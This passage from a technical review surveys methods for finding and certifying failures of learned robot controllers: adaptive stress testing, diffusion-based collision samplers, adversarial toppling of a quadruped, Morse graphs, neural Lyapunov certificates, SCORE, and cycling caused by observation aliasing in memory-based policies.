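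Sinha and colleagues also plotted the tracks on which the agents failed in two dimensions. AttentionAgentRacer's failures formed two groups, and WorldModelRacer's formed one. These groups suggest separate failure regions, but only in the space of track shapes, and the researchers did not establish where the regions end.

### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a system fail. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, describe the method as a reinforcement learning problem in which a second agent chooses the disturbances w(t). The goal is to maximise

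∏ ρ(w(t)), subject to the run ending in failure

At each step, the second agent's reward is log ρ(w(t)), plus credit for moving closer to failure and a bonus for reaching it. Unlikely disturbances therefore lower its total reward. Engineers have used this approach on aircraft collision-avoidance software, flight management systems and the procedures autonomous cars use to avoid pedestrians.

The result is a single trajectory, or a disturbance policy that produces such trajectories. Lipkis and Agogino describe a drone whose height changes by a random amount each second for five seconds, with a standard deviation of one metre. It fails if it drops more than 15 metres. The most likely failure is five drops of about three metres each, because an even spread minimises the sum of the squared drops. This path does not give the probability of failure, which is 9.85 × 10⁻¹².

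It also does not show whether another kind of failure is almost as likely. Corso and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a pendulum that a rule-based controller tries to keep upright against random torques. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but adaptive stress testing concentrated on one side.

Corso and colleagues' own method, which learns proposals by reinforcement learning, had similar trouble when it used only one proposal. With continuous torques, its estimates averaged 51% too low with a spread of only 2% between trials, as one would expect if every trial missed the falls to one of two equally likely sides. With two proposals, each learned from the failures it was most likely to produce. One specialised in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right, and the average error dropped to 10%. Plain sampling with the same 50,000 rollouts had an average error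 of 103%.

The two ways to fall were obvious in this test, but a tester often does not know how many proposals are needed. Early trials with high-dimensional disturbances also failed, so the method may not yet suit a humanoid with many joints.

### Sampling around the most likely failure

Lipkis and Agogino's 2025 method uses adaptive stress testing to find a starting point for Markov chain sampling. At each step, the method changes the disturbances at random and rejects the change if the run no longer fails, as splitting does in a deterministic loop. A new failing sequence w′ replaces w with probability min(1, ρ(w′)/ρ(w)), so more probable failures appear more often among the samples.

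These samples do not reveal the total probability of failure. For that, the method samples from densities between the reference distribution and the failures:

q_θ(w) = ρ(w) exp(βd(w)/ln θ), with θ between 0 and 1

Here d(w) is the closest the run comes to failure, and β is a scale factor. When θ is close to 0, the exponential is close to 1 and the samples are ordinary runs. As θ approaches 1, only failures, the runs with d = 0, keep any weight. The logarithm of the failure probability is the average of −βd/(θ(ln θ)²) over random values of θ and samples from the corresponding densities.

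For the falling drone, the method used 100,000 learning runs and 10 million sampling runs. It estimated the logarithm of the failure probability as −25.48, with a standard error of 0.58, while the true value is −25.34. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs on average to produce one failure. Over 1,000 repetitions, however, the method's estimates averaged about 0.7 standard errors too high, which makes the probability about 50% too high.

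The other test was a hovering drone whose hand-written controller had a programming error. The controller should have ignored only small displacements from the centre, but it also ignored any position close to either diagonal. If random gusts pushed the drone along a diagonal, the controller did nothing to bring it back. The learning stage found this route in about 10,000 runs, while 10 million ordinary runs produced no failures.

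The corridors have four arms, one towards each corner. A chain that moves in small steps may have difficulty crossing between arms, because the drone recovers from most positions in between. The sampled failures still showed some of the learning stage's bias, which faded as sampling continued. Lipkis and Agogino did not report a failure probability for this drone, and neither of their tests used a learned controller.

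### Generating collisions with diffusion models

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained diffusion models to generate many different failures. In their simulation, the car under test approaches a four-way intersection from the south while another car, the intruder, arrives from one of the four roads. The car under test measures the intruder's position and velocity with a noisy sensor. The diffusion model generates the sensor errors for a whole run, 23 steps with four numbers each, and a collision counts as a failure. The car under test follows a fixed rule-based driver model, so the results are not direct evidence about trained driving policies.

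Training proceeds in stages, as in the cross-entropy method. The closest 10% of each batch sets the distance limit for the runs the model learns from. The model also receives the cars' initial positions and speeds, so it can generate failures for any chosen start.

To check the results, Wang and colleagues ran about 771 million ordinary simulations over three weeks and collected at least 1,000 collisions for each of the intruder's four roads. Coverage in the table is roughly the share of these collisions that have a generated collision close by.

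| Intruder's road | Collision probability | Share of generated runs that collide | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 0.80 | no collisions found |
| West | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The diffusion model did best in the south scenario, where collisions were rarest. It produced collisions about 150,000 times as often as random sensor noise did and still covered most of the known kinds. In the west scenario, it missed more than half of the known kinds. The collision probabilities come from the ordinary simulations, not the diffusion model, and depend on a noise level that Wang and colleagues chose to get a reasonable number of failures.

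Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) explain in a follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, why each scenario has its own model. They first tried to train one model on all four scenarios, but collisions with intruders from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model overlooked failures from the other roads. If the intruder were equally likely to come from any road, the table's probabilities imply that 87% of collisions would involve an intruder from the north and only about one in 600 an intruder from the south.

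Separate models solved this problem because the researchers could divide the runs by road in advance, which they could not have done for an unknown failure type. A rare failure type within one scenario could disappear from the training data in the same way, and the tester would notice only by comparing the generated failures with a large independent sample.

The follow-up also compressed each model's 1,000 denoising steps into one, so that a car could generate possible failures while driving. Generating 1,000 samples then took 0.28 seconds instead of 25. In the north scenario, the share of generated runs that collided rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, but coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20. A sampler can therefore find failures more often but find fewer kinds. A planner that avoided the collisions generated by the compressed models still crashed less than the original driver model, with 11 crashes compared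 with 29 in 130,000 simulated runs each.

### Toppling a real quadruped

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for disturbances that make a robot with a trained walking policy fall, and tested the ones they found on a physical ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. The policy had been part of the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves, and rarely failed in the field.

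A second network, the adversary, learned to choose disturbances every 0.02 seconds. It could add up to 3 degrees of error to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, command speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second in any horizontal direction, and command turns of up to 0.5 radians per second. In simulation, it could also push on the feet with up to 15 newtons. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step. The adversary lost reward for every step the robot stayed up and gained reward for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its motors.

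The adversary used hostile commands and orientation errors of up to 3 degrees to destabilise the robot on flat ground, both in simulation and in the laboratory. The laboratory runs stopped just before the robot hit the floor. The attack failed in both settings when the errors were at most 2 degrees. The larger errors are realistic, because the robot's estimator was wrong by almost 3 degrees at times during normal indoor walking. For the same failure to happen by chance, the errors would have to follow a harmful pattern while the robot was receiving harmful commands, and the study does not estimate how likely that is.

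The adversary could not topple the robot using only orientation errors, only commands or only foot forces, but it could using any two of them together. Testing one kind of disturbance at a time would therefore have found no failures.

Shi and colleagues compared the search with random pushes on a simpler walking policy in simulation. Four standard push tests, with forces of up to 100 newtons, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary toppled the robot every time. These results are compatible because the probability of a fall under random pushes could be as high as about 0.3% and still plausibly produce no falls in 1,000 trials. In a separate contest, 100 volunteers with a robotics background each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot, and only three succeeded. Those three took between 4 and 11.5 seconds, while an adversary under similar restrictions took 1.4 seconds.

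Each adversary tends to settle on one kind of attack. Shi and colleagues deliberately left sideways pushes out of one policy's training, and the first adversary toppled it by pushing from the left. After they retrained the policy against that attack, a second adversary toppled it from the right. Retraining also made the competition policy more robust, and new adversaries failed against it even with errors of up to 5 degrees. Shi and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee finding every weakness.

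### Changing the robot's motors and body

In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) altered the simulated robot itself rather than its starting state or sensors. They multiplied the torque at each joint by a constant factor to imitate a faulty motor, and used an evolutionary search to find the factors that most reduced the average reward. A four-legged robot called Ant lost much of its reward once the torques could change by 30%, but a humanoid kept its reward even with changes of up to 50%.

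In *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) ran a similar search over the length or thickness of body parts. The humanoid was the most vulnerable of the three robots. Changes of up to 1% significantly reduced its reward, and changes of up to 10% brought it close to zero. The length search made the two sides of its body unequal, while the thickness search made its head heavier and most other parts thinner, so it fell backwards.

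The humanoid's resistance to torque changes is less certain than its weakness to body changes. The evolutionary search did no better than random search on the humanoid's 17 joints, so both may have missed a harmful combination. The two studies also trained their humanoids with different reward formulas, so they tested different policies.

Both studies measured reward, which can be a poor indicator of falls. When Shi and colleagues trained an adversary only to minimise the walking policy's reward, the robot followed its commands badly but did not fall. Azakami and colleagues' simulations show falls, but neither study estimates how likely the harmful alterations are. Each alteration also changes the physics f, and therefore the closed loop, so the searches found altered robots on which the policy does badly, not a basin of the original loop.

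### From failing runs to basins

All of these studies define failure by an event or a score, and none tests whether the initial states that lead to failure share an attractor. A fall or collision ends the run, so these failures share an artificial sink state.

A controller can score low because it is stuck or because it is slow. In the standard mountain car task, reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each step at full power subtracts 0.1. A car that reaches the goal after 101 such steps scores 89.9, which counts as a failure in Sinha and colleagues' test. Another failing car might rock in the valley forever. To separate the two, a tester could rerun the failing starts without a time limit and group them by where they settle. Such reruns would also show whether a low-scoring racing agent had left the track for good or was slowly finding its way back.

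The failures that Shi and colleagues found need a different check, because the adversary keeps disturbing the robot until it falls. The tester could switch off the disturbances at successive moments and see when the robot stops recovering. The last state from which it recovers and the first from which it falls would lie on opposite sides of the basin boundary, and edge tracking needs two such states to start.

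In Uesato and colleagues' search, the highest-ranked poses caused a fall only about once in 33 runs. This could mean that about 3% of those poses always cause a fall, or that most of them cause one about 3% of the time because of randomness during the run. Running each pose many times would distinguish these possibilities. If some poses always cause a fall, testing slightly changed versions of them would show how far the failure region extends.

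## Mapping the state space and certifying safe regions

A guided search can miss failures that its score does not lead it to. Mapping methods avoid this by dividing a region of state space into cells and working out where the system can go from each one. Lyapunov methods look for a function that decreases along every trajectory in the region. Finding one proves that all the trajectories reach the goal. Both approaches account for every state in the region, but the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables.

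### Morse graphs

Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, describe a mapping method that needs only a simulator and no formula for the controller. It has four steps:

1. Divide a box in state space into equal cells, and run the closed loop for a short time τ from every corner of every cell.
2. Around each end state, draw a ball of radius Ld/2. Here d is the diagonal of a cell, and L is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the distance between two trajectories can grow in time τ. Draw an arrow from each cell to every cell that the balls from its corners touch.
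3. Find the strongly connected components, which are groups of cells where arrows lead from every cell to every other. A component with at least one arrow inside it is a recurrent set, where the loop might stay forever. The Morse graph has one node for each recurrent set and shows which sets can lead to which.
4. Treat each recurrent set with no way out as the location of an attractor. Its basin includes every cell from which the arrows lead to no other recurrent set.

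Every point in a cell is within d/2 of the nearest corner, so its end state is within Ld/2 of that corner's end state. The balls therefore ensure that the arrows include every possible move from the cell, along with some that never occur. As a result, every attractor inside the box lies in some recurrent set, even if it is hidden in Kuznetsov's sense.

### A seven-cell example

Suppose that a single number x between 0 and 7 describes a robot, which rests on the floor at x = 1 and stands at x = 6. In time τ, the loop takes x to

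f(x) = 1 for x ≤ 2, 1 + 5(x − 2)/3 for x between 2 and 5, and 6 for x ≥ 5

The basin boundary is at 3.5, where f(x) = x. The steepest slope is 5/3, so L = 5/3. With seven cells of width 1, each ball has a radius of 5/6.

| Cell | Range of x | End states of the corners | Range after enlargement | Arrows to cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 1 and 1 | 0.17–1.83 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 1 and 1 | 0.17–1.83 | 1, 2 |
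| 3 | 2–3 | 1 and 2.67 | 0.17–3.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 2.67 and 4.33 | 1.83–5.17 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 4–5 | 4.33 and 6 | 3.5–6.83 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 6 | 5–6 | 6 and 6 | 5.17–6.83 | 6, 7 |
| 7 | 6–7 | 6 and 6 | 5.17–6.83 | 6, 7 |

Cells 1 and 2 lead only to themselves and each other, so they form a recurrent set with no way out. This set contains the fallen state. Cells 6 and 7 form another such set, which contains the standing state. Cells 3, 4 and 5 form a third recurrent set, because arrows run both ways between 3 and 4 and between 4 and 5. The Morse graph therefore has three nodes, and the node for cells 3, 4 and 5 leads to both of the others.

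The map proves that every start in cells 6 and 7 ends up standing, but leaves cells 3, 4 and 5 unassigned. Every start in cell 5 also ends up standing, but the cell is unassigned because of the enlargement. With cells a quarter as wide, the unassigned stretch shrinks from 3 units to 1.5.

If the rollout time τ is very short, each trajectory ends close to where it started, so each ball overlaps the cell it came from and the whole space looks recurrent. If τ is long, L is usually larger and the balls cover more cells.

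A recurrent set may therefore contain no trajectory that stays in it. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) uses software that can divide a doubtful set into smaller cells. If the set then disappears, no trajectory stays there. The software also computes the Conley index, a topological quantity that depends on how the arrows carry a region into itself. A nontrivial index proves that some trajectory stays in the region forever, but a trivial index doesn't show whether one does.

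### Results for trained controllers

Vieira and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a car that cannot reverse, and an acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. They compared it with a neural Lyapunov method, which starts from a region known to be safe and trains a network to trace the basin outwards. They used dense simulation to find the true basins. The linear-quadratic controllers in the table are optimal for a linear model of the system.

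| System and controller | State variables | True basin, share of the space | Found by Morse graph | Found by neural Lyapunov method | Steps simulated for Morse graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, learned | 2 | 18.6% | 98.5% | 30.2% | 6.6 million |
| Pendulum, linear-quadratic | 2 | 38.6% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 6.6 million |
| Car, learned | 3 | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 520 million |
| Car, linear-quadratic | 3 | 8.6% | 0% | 7.6% | 520 million |
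| Acrobot, linear-quadratic | 4 | 100% | 96.4% | 89.1% | 1.1 billion |
| Acrobot, learned then linear-quadratic | 4 | 100% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 2.1 billion |

For the learned pendulum controller, the neural method also needed 342 million steps, about 50 times as many as the Morse graph.

The method failed on the linear-quadratic car controller. It found one "attractor" that covered 74% of the state space and assigned no part of the true basin. The grid was too coarse to separate the different motions, so the map was uninformative, though not wrong. The rival methods wrongly labelled some starts near the goal as safe, although the trajectories from those starts leave the box because the car cannot reverse.

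The 100% result for the learned car controller shows only that every start reaches a large ring-shaped set containing the goal, not that every start reaches the goal itself. The method reported this ring as the attractor because the car drives a loop to correct its direction when it reaches the goal facing the wrong way, and this loop looks recurrent on a coarse grid. A finer grid produced a smaller attractor.

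A coarse grid could hide a rare failure in the same way. If the grid cannot separate a small unwanted attractor from the desired one, both end up in the same recurrent set, and the map correctly shows everything converging to that set.

An underestimate of L is more dangerous because it can make the map wrong. Vieira and colleagues note that in practice only an estimate is available. The robot with a narrow strip of fatal pushes near −2, for example, has an enormous true L, but an estimate from sampled trajectories would almost certainly miss the strip, as would rollouts from cell corners. Loops that jump, such as the flawed weak-motor pendulum at 3mgl, may have no finite L.

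### From two variables to a humanoid

Mapping the acrobot took roughly 170 to 320 times as many simulation steps as mapping the pendulum, even though the acrobot's grid was much coarser. The pendulum's grid had 65,536 cells, or 256 per axis, while the acrobot's had about a million, or 32 per axis. At 256 cells per axis, the acrobot would need 4.3 billion cells and about 4.5 to 8.6 trillion steps.

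A simulated humanoid in later work by the same group has 67 state variables. A grid with 32 cells along each axis would have 32⁶⁷ cells, or about 7 × 10¹⁰⁰. Even two cells per axis would give about 1.5 × 10²⁰. A computer that finished a billion rollouts per second would need about 4,700 years to run one from each cell, and the resulting map would distinguish only the upper and lower halves of each variable's range.

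### Maps in a compressed space

A controller often confines a complicated robot to a small part of its state space. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) uses this to shrink the grid. It trains an encoder that turns each state into two numbers, a decoder that recovers the state from them, and a third network that predicts how the two numbers change over time. It then computes a Morse graph of the predicted motion in this two-dimensional latent space. For a bistable test system with 12 variables, the latent grid needs about 2,000 cells, compared with about 2.7 million for the full grid.

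The main tests used the 67-variable humanoid, which was learning to get up, and a real 96-variable, three-fingered hand that pushed a cube. Precision is the share of starts labelled safe that succeed, and recall is the share of successful starts labelled safe. With 1,000 training trajectories, the humanoid's map had 91% precision and 91% recall. With 3,072 trajectories, the hand's map had 90% precision and 97% recall.

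These figures are a poor measure of how well the maps find failures, because most starts succeeded. When Vieira and colleagues used three latent dimensions for the humanoid, the map labelled every start safe and had a precision of 89%, which implies that about 89 in every 100 test starts succeeded. The two-dimensional map must then have labelled about 81 of those 89 safe, along with about 8 of the 11 that failed, so it missed nearly three quarters of the failures.

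A harder version of the task, in which the controller succeeds from 50–65% of the space, is a fairer test. The humanoid map had 78% precision and 96% recall on that version, so it probably labelled as safe between a quarter and a half of the starting states from which the controller fails. On the original humanoid task, doubling L to make the map more cautious raised precision by only one percentage point and cut recall from 91% to 56%.

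The method also assumes that a failure attractor exists and appears in the data. Vieira and colleagues restarted every training run that yielded fewer than two attractors. They warn that without enough data near the boundary between success and failure, the map yields only one attractor. Random trajectories are unlikely to supply such data for a very rare failure.

Bailon and colleagues give a condition under which a latent map proves something about the real system. Let E be the encoder, g the latent motion and f the real motion. Suppose that g carries a latent region N into its own interior with a margin τ_g. If

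|g(E(x)) − E(f(x))| < τ_g for every state x that E maps into N

and the largest mismatch is strictly below the margin, then the real system also carries the corresponding set of states into its interior. That set contains an attractor, provided that N contains encodings of real states. In practice, as Bailon and colleagues say, checking the condition is impossible or computationally intractable.

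Their examples include a population model with three variables. A direct map of the model showed two attractors, while the latent map showed three. The prediction error around the third was too large for the condition to hold, so the result didn't establish whether that attractor was real. The third attractor disappeared when they made the latent grid coarser.

The opposite error, in which an encoder maps two real attractors to the same latent region, matters more for rare failures. The condition would still hold. It guarantees that trajectories stay in the corresponding set of states, but not that they all settle into the desired motion.

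*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) builds latent maps from short image sequences instead of full states. With three latent dimensions, the humanoid map had 100% precision, so no failing test start received a safe label, but its recall was 73%. Retraining on noisy images lowered the F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.84 to 0.30.

Aladin and colleagues describe an attractor's region of attraction as all the cells with some path to it. By that definition, cell 4 in the seven-cell example would belong to the regions of both the standing and the fallen state. *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (2025) avoids this overlap by including a cell only if, after some number of steps, every path from it has entered the set of cells reachable from the attractor.

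### Meshes of the states a policy reaches

Another way to reduce the number of cells is to keep the full state but create a cell only when the robot enters it. Gillen and Byl (2020), in *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies*, did this for a simulated one-legged hopper with 12 state variables. Starting from the state at the top of a hop, they applied each push from a fixed list and recorded the state at the top of the next hop. They added each new state to a queue and applied the same pushes to it, until no new cells appeared. All falls led to a single absorbing failure state.

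How quickly such a mesh grows as its cells shrink depends on the set of states the policy reaches. If the number of cells of width s is proportional to (1/s)^D, D is the mesh dimension. With 100 random pushes of 5 to 15 newtons, D was 3.83 for a policy trained in the usual way with some noise. At that dimension, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by about 14, compared with 4,096 for a full 12-dimensional grid. Gillen and Byl also trained policies with a reward that favours compact motion, which reduced D to 3.16.

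The mesh also gives an estimate of the time to failure. Let T be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one cell to another in one hop. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, because of the absorbing failure state. The second largest, λ₂, is approximately the chance of surviving one more hop once the gait has settled. The expected number of hops before a fall is therefore about

1/(1 − λ₂)

The finest mesh in this test gave a mean time to failure of 110.2 hops, which corresponds to a 0.9% chance of falling per hop. The mean in 2,500 direct simulations was 85 hops, with a standard deviation of 80 and therefore a sampling error of only about 1.6. The mesh thus overestimated the time to failure by roughly 30%. One likely reason is that it uses a single recorded state to represent every state in a cell.

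Unlike a Morse graph, this mesh has no enlargement step, so it can miss transitions even between the cells it contains. It also omits states that the chosen pushes never reach. If a 20-newton push would send the hopper into a circling or stuck motion, a mesh built with pushes of up to 15 newtons might not include that motion. The mesh does show where the known failures come from. Gillen and Byl found that 99% of the falls started from states that lay close together, which gives a designer an obvious region to work on.

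### Lyapunov certificates

A Lyapunov function V works like a height that falls as the system approaches its goal. In continuous time, with the goal at x = 0 and the closed loop written as ẋ = f(x), the conditions are

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V̇(x) = ∇V(x)ᵀf(x) < 0 for every x other than 0 with V(x) ≤ c

The quantity V̇ is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, the corresponding condition is that V must decrease at every step.

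A sublevel set is the set of states with V(x) ≤ c. If it is closed and bounded and the conditions hold throughout it, no trajectory can leave, because V would have to rise above c. Every trajectory in the set then converges to the goal, a standard result stated in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025). Checking V̇ on an arbitrary region is not enough, because a trajectory could leave that region while V is still falling.

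The certificate also rules out every other attractor in the set, whether a rest point, a cycle or a chaotic set. Any such attractor would be closed and bounded, so V would have a minimum at some state on it. The trajectory from that state would stay on the attractor while V fell below its minimum there, which is a contradiction. The proof does not depend on the kind of failure, so a Lyapunov certificate excludes hidden attractors as well as familiar ones.

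With random disturbances, the guarantee becomes a probability. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, replace V̇ with the average rate of change of V, and show that a trajectory from x₀ stays in the sublevel set and converges with probability at least

1 − V(x₀)/c

If V never rises on average, its chance of ever climbing from V(x₀) to c is at most V(x₀)/c. For this bound to guarantee a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, V(x₀) must be below c/100,000. If V grows with the square of the distance from the goal, the start must be within about 0.3% of the distance from the goal to the edge of the set where V < c. The result of Su and colleagues also assumes that the noise vanishes at the goal, so it does not cover a robot that random gusts keep pushing while it stands.

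### What a verifier checks

Researchers often represent V with a neural network and train it on sampled states. This training cannot rule out violations between the samples, so a separate program has to search the whole region for a counterexample, meaning a state where V is not positive or V̇ is not negative.

Several methods can check these conditions. SMT solvers such as dReal split the region into boxes and use intervals to bound V and V̇ in each one, much as interval proofs do for periodic orbits. If the bounds rule out a counterexample in every box, the conditions hold throughout the region. Branch-and-bound verifiers also split the region, and concentrate on the boxes where the bounds are too loose to prove the conditions. Mixed-integer programs treat each ReLU unit as a choice between its two linear pieces and optimise over all the combinations.

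If the verifier finds a counterexample, the training program adds that state to its data and tries again. Some designs leave the verifier less to check. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx

where φ is a neural network and P is a positive definite matrix. This V is positive away from the goal whatever the network's weights are, so only the decrease condition needs checking.

Near the goal, the Lyapunov function V and its time derivative V̇ both approach zero, so rounding and loose bounds can make their signs impossible to determine. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026, *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*) therefore exclude a small ball around the goal from the solver's search and prove stability there by linearising the system. Without that separate proof, the certificate would not rule out a small cycle inside the ball.

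The proof also depends on the model. Hu and colleagues first identify the equations from recorded data, assuming that their list of candidate terms includes every term in the true equations. If friction or a delay is missing from that list, the certificate may not hold for the real machine, even if it is valid for the model.

### How large a system can be

Neural Lyapunov proofs have so far covered small systems. The systems that Hu and colleagues certified include a magnetic levitation device with three state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up branch and bound by running it on graphics processors and tests six systems, but the computation still grows rapidly with dimension. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) enlarges a certified region without retraining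 and leaves systems with more variables to future work.

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, compared several methods on a family of test systems of increasing size, with ten minutes for each attempt. Two combinations of neural networks and SMT solvers worked only up to two variables, and a third worked up to ten. Sum-of-squares programming, which uses convex optimisation to find a polynomial V, worked up to 20. These limits apply to one family of systems and one time limit, and methods that exploit sparse or modular structure may go further. A 67-variable humanoid is still far beyond these sizes, and its equations are less regular than those of the test systems because it makes and breaks contact with the floor.

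### Replacing the proof with statistics

SCORE is Zanotta and colleagues' own method, and it handled 500 variables within the same ten minutes. Instead of proving that V̇ is negative everywhere, it estimates the largest value of V̇ from samples. The estimate covers the states between a small sublevel set, which a separate local proof must cover, and the larger one to be certified. The procedure is:

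1. Start many random searches across the region. Each one moves uphill on V̇ with some added noise, and any step that would leave the region is projected back.
2. Divide the searches into blocks and keep only the largest final value of V̇ in each block.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution, the standard family for describing the maximum of many samples, to these block maxima. It has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. When ξ is negative, the distribution has a highest possible value, μ − σ/ξ.
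4. Resample the block maxima many times and refit, to get an upper confidence limit on that highest value.
5. Accept the region if the limit is below zero and the block maxima pass a goodness-of-fit test.

On a two-variable oscillator with a known basin, sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the basin's area. SCORE certified 83% with the same V, but only 37% with its own, simpler V.

The 500-variable system was linear, so its eigenvalues determine whether it is stable, without any sampling. The test therefore shows that the procedure runs at that size, but not that it can find an isolated failure in a complicated control loop.

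In high dimensions, a small error in ξ can also make the estimated maximum far too low. Zanotta and colleagues show that ξ should be −2/N near a smooth peak in N dimensions. For N = 500, ξ is −0.004, which puts the estimated maximum 250σ above μ. If the fit gives −0.02 instead, the estimated maximum is only 50σ above μ.

Now suppose that V̇ is at most −0.2 in most of the region but rises to +1 in a narrow spike. A small unwanted attractor would cause something like this, because V̇ cannot be negative everywhere on it. Suppose also that the spike, including all the slopes that lead up to it, fills 10⁻⁸ of the region's volume. If SCORE starts 100,000 searches, the chance that any of them begins in the spike is about 0.1%. The others climb towards −0.2, because no slope outside the spike leads to it, and their noise is unlikely to carry them into such a small volume.

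The extreme-value distribution can then fit the block maxima well, with an upper limit just above −0.2, and SCORE accepts the region. Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.99% would make little difference, because it covers errors in the fit, not peaks that no search visited. Importance sampling and splitting can miss the strip of pushes near −2 in the same way.

In 500 dimensions, the spike can be wide and still fill only a tiny fraction of the volume, because a ball with 90% of the radius of another has only about 10⁻²³ of its volume.

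SCORE's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the searches have run long enough to reach their stationary distribution, which weights each state in proportion to exp(V̇/T), where T is the noise level. At a low enough T, most of that weight would be on the spike, and the searches would find it. But reaching the distribution may take as long as finding the spike by chance. The theorem also requires the highest points of V̇ to be isolated, without flat tops, which would exclude a cycle along which V̇ is zero at every state.

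Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run generally cannot show that the searches have covered the region, and that passing the goodness-of-fit test does not show it either. They therefore call the result a conditional statistical certificate.

### States outside the certified region

A state outside a certified region is unclassified, not unsafe. The loop may fail from there, but the verifier may also have run out of time, or V may be a poor choice. Take the linear system

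ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂

Every state of the system converges to zero, but V = x₁² + x₂² cannot certify any region because V̇ is positive wherever x₁ = x₂, except at zero. For the same system, V = x₁² + 5x₂² certifies the whole plane because V̇ is negative everywhere except at zero.

The 83% and 37% that SCORE certified for the oscillator differ for the same reason. Hu and colleagues likewise note that the real basin of their levitation device is larger than the one they certified. Unassigned cells in a Morse graph can also be safe, as cell 5 in the example is.

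Failures can also lie just outside a proof's coverage, as they did for the mountain car controller whose proof covered only starts at rest. It therefore makes sense to start rollouts from the unclassified states. If a valid certificate covers 95% of the reference distribution and the tester samples starts only from the other 5%, about 15,000 runs without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the overall failure probability is below 10⁻⁵. Sampling from the whole distribution would take about 300,000 runs.

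## Repeating failures in policies with memory, cameras or language

Maps and certificates start from a list of state variables. For a robot that acts on camera images or an agent built on a language model, that list must include whatever the controller carries over from one step to the next.

### The enlarged state

Let o(t) be the observation at time t, such as a camera image, and h(t) the controller's memory. The loop then has two parts:

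s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(o(t), h(t)), w(t))

h(t+1) = m(h(t), o(t))

Here s is the state of the machine and its surroundings, and m is the rule that updates the memory. The state of the whole loop is the pair (s, h). In a recurrent network, h is the activity that feeds back into the network at the next step. If a policy plans several actions at once and executes them before taking another image, h includes the planned actions it has not yet executed. In a language-model loop, h is the context, which is all the text the model receives as input.

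If the tester leaves h out, the same start can seem to have several outcomes. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* gives an example with agents that solve the same maze several times in a row, returning to the start after each attempt but keeping their memory. In a new maze, an agent most often took about 250 steps to settle on a route. When the researchers set the relevant part of its memory to values from the best route, the agent followed that route immediately, and the most common settling time fell to about 50 steps.

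### How identical observations cause a cycle

Suppose a robot learns to wipe a table by copying a person. The person moves the cloth from A to B and back three times, then leaves from A. After three of the four visits to A, the next move is to B. A policy that receives only the current position and always takes the most common action will therefore move to B every time and wipe forever. This is an example of observation aliasing, because the visits to A differ in how many wipes the person has completed, but the observation is the same each time.

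If the policy instead chooses at random, in the same proportions as the demonstrations, it has a 1/4 chance of leaving at each visit to A. The wiping is then a long transient, and about 6% of runs are still wiping after ten visits.

The cycle disappears if the policy receives the last six positions, which distinguish the fourth visit from the third. Five positions are not enough. Planning seven moves ahead also works, because every demonstrated sequence of that length from the first visit includes the departure, as do the shorter sequences that remain at later visits. With plans of four moves, the robot is still trapped, because the most common sequence from A is B, A, B, A, which ends back at A.

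### Cycling in imitation-trained manipulators

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in diffusion policies, which are diffusion models that generate sequences of robot actions from recent images. Many of these policies receive only the last one or two images and carry out several planned actions before receiving new images. The number of actions they carry out is called the execution horizon.

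The main experiments used four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, fitting a gear and doing kitchen chores. Each policy received two frames and predicted 15 actions. For policies trained on human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as the execution horizon grew. Zeng and colleagues then trained the same kind of policy on demonstrations from automatic experts, whose actions depended only on information the policy also had. These policies succeeded most often at or near a horizon of one action, and less often at longer horizons.

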